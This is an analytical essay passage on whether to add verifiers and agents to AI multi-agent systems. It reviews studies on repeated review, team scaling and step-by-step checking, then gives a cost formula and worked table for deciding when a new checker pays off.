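Instead of adding a verifier, the shop could have its existing one review the work again. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In one version, the reviewer wrote questions after its first review, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new session reviewed the work again with the answers. In another, a new session reviewed the work a second time without seeing anything from the first review. These are the averages per piece.

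| | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 |

The second review with answers raised eight or nine false alarms for each additional error it found, and the second review from scratch raised about ten. Song's text also gives a figure of four or five, which these counts don't support. Song concludes that one review is best.

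Later reviews seem to go wrong because each one adds new false alarms, while most of the real errors it finds were already caught by the first review. This explanation is simpler than Song's, which is that the reviewer invents faults because it has to report something new after the easy errors are gone. Song's explanation also doesn't account for the fresh session, which had no information about the first review and still added 4.5 false alarms, nearly as many as the first review had raised.

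The questions and answers led reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers. Telling the reviewer not to do this reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

The results probably make repeated review look worse than it is. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it identified a real error. The reported precision fell from 30% to 20% in the version with answers, but this calculation also penalised the reviewer for reporting the same error twice. Without the duplicates, which a program could merge, precision fell from about 34% to 26%.

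Repeating the review in the same session seems to be even worse. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier experiment with the same samples, repeated reviews in one session found a smaller share of all five types of error than single reviews did.

Whether one review is best also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Song compared the versions by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall but doesn't account for these costs. If a double refund costs the shop fifty times as much as dismissing a false alarm, a second review is well worth running even if it raises nine false alarms for each new fault it finds.

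### More agents, more coordination

Designers often add several agents at once, some to share the work and some to check it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely. One kind of team did 80.8% better than the single agent at financial analysis, and another did 70% worse at planning tasks set in Minecraft.

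The financial tasks divided naturally, since one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The planning tasks didn't divide naturally, since a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only one agent did anything necessary.

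Every system had the same total budget for reasoning, so using some of it on messages left less for the task. A company that pays for a larger budget might therefore see smaller losses.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because they had less to gain. This finding held up best in the study's statistical checks. The study's strongest models were of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and newer models will exceed 45% on many more tasks.

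In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause and are a poor guide to how many more tasks fail. The independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, the teams with an orchestrator on 54% and the single agent on 53%.

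The orchestrator offset most of the harm the additional agents had done, but the whole team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and was no more successful. The comparison with independent teams overstates the orchestrator's benefit, because those teams joined their answers together without comparing them or voting.

Coordination also introduces failures that a single agent can't have, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the rate of these failures at 1.8% for teams with an orchestrator and 12.4% when the agents could also message one another directly.

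Larger groups have similar problems when they debate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. On two sets of questions, letting the agents look up documents reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. The models were fairly small, but the contrast supports the coverage table's advice to look for new evidence before adding another reader.

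Large teams also use more tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens, and total use kept rising.

### Checking every step

A designer can also have a verifier check each step instead of only the result. This could catch a mistake before other agents build on it, but it multiplies the number of checks.

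Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-ProVe*, tested step-by-step checking in several multi-agent systems. At each step, the system produced several possible continuations, a verifier scored them, and the system continued with the highest-scoring one. This did not consistently improve performance. On competition mathematics, it mainly made the system more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time, and rarely helped it solve problems that were otherwise beyond its ability.

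How the check was done mattered more than how often it was done. Language models used as judges mostly did better than models trained specifically to give scores. A judge that saw only the current step often did about as well as one that saw the full history. When a system's history was very long, giving the judge a summary improved accuracy and used far fewer tokens.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had better results with a similar method. On customer-service and computer-terminal tasks, the success rate rose steadily as the verifier chose among more candidate actions at each step, up to nine. The results may differ because these tests seem to have used one agent at a time. Venkataramani and colleagues note that checking steps already works for single agents, and that teams vary much more in how they reach an answer. Part of the improvement must also come from generating more candidates rather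 than from the verifier.

Checking only the finished result avoids most of this overhead. It worked well in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, where having the verifier choose among complete solutions raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points on a software benchmark and by 18.5 and 21.3 points on two sets of competition problems.

Showing a verifier more evidence has a drawback too, since the verifier uses more tokens. *MAS-Loop* (2026) trained a small model to judge multi-agent systems from either a description of the design or a record of the system running. With only the description, it did worse on one set of questions than all three large models it was compared against. With the record, it matched or slightly beat a large model that saw the same record, but judging from the record took about four times as many tokens.

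### When to add a checker

The engineer can weigh these costs by looking only at what the new checker would change. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests the same approach, comparing two designs that differ by one agent by the effect of that agent alone. For a given number of changes, she should add the checker only if

*c* × *H* > *a* × *D* + *R*.

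- *c* is the number of faults that the new checker catches and the existing ones miss.
- *H* is the average harm from releasing one of those faults.
- *a* is the number of additional sound changes that the system rejects.
- *D* is the harm from rejecting a sound change, including the time someone spends sorting it out.
- *R* is the running cost of the checker, including any delay to changes that pass.

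For the second verifier in the worked example, *c* is about 11 and *a* is about 30. If it were free to run, it would be worth adding whenever *H* is more than about 2.7 times *D*. Running costs raise that break-even point. The table assumes 1,000 changes and a *D* of $50.

| Running cost per change | A missed fault must cost at least | As a multiple of a false reject |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $133 | 2.7 |
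| $1 | $223 | 4.5 |
| $4 | $491 | 9.8 |

If a missed fault costs the shop $500, the second verifier is worth having at any of these prices, but only barely at $4 per change. If the shop can undo most faults for $20, the second verifier isn't worth having even if it's free.

The engineer can estimate *c* and *a* before deciding whether to add the new verifier. She runs it on real changes and planted faults for a few weeks, recording its verdicts without letting them block anything. She counts only the planted faults that got past the existing checks. If the shop has few faults, the estimate of *c* will be uncertain, and she should check whether halving it would change her decision.

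A silent trial can't show how people and agents behave once they rely on the new verifier, so after switching it on, she should keep measuring the worker's fault rate and the first verifier's recall. If either gets worse, the new verifier is catching faults that it helped to cause, and *c* overstates its value.

The same rule applies to existing checkers. Rajasekaran's evaluator, for example, stopped being useful on some tasks when a better model took over the work. But a checker that has caught nothing for a year may still be useful, because the faults it was meant to catch may not have occurred. Before removing it, the engineer can plant a few of those faults and see whether anything else catches them.
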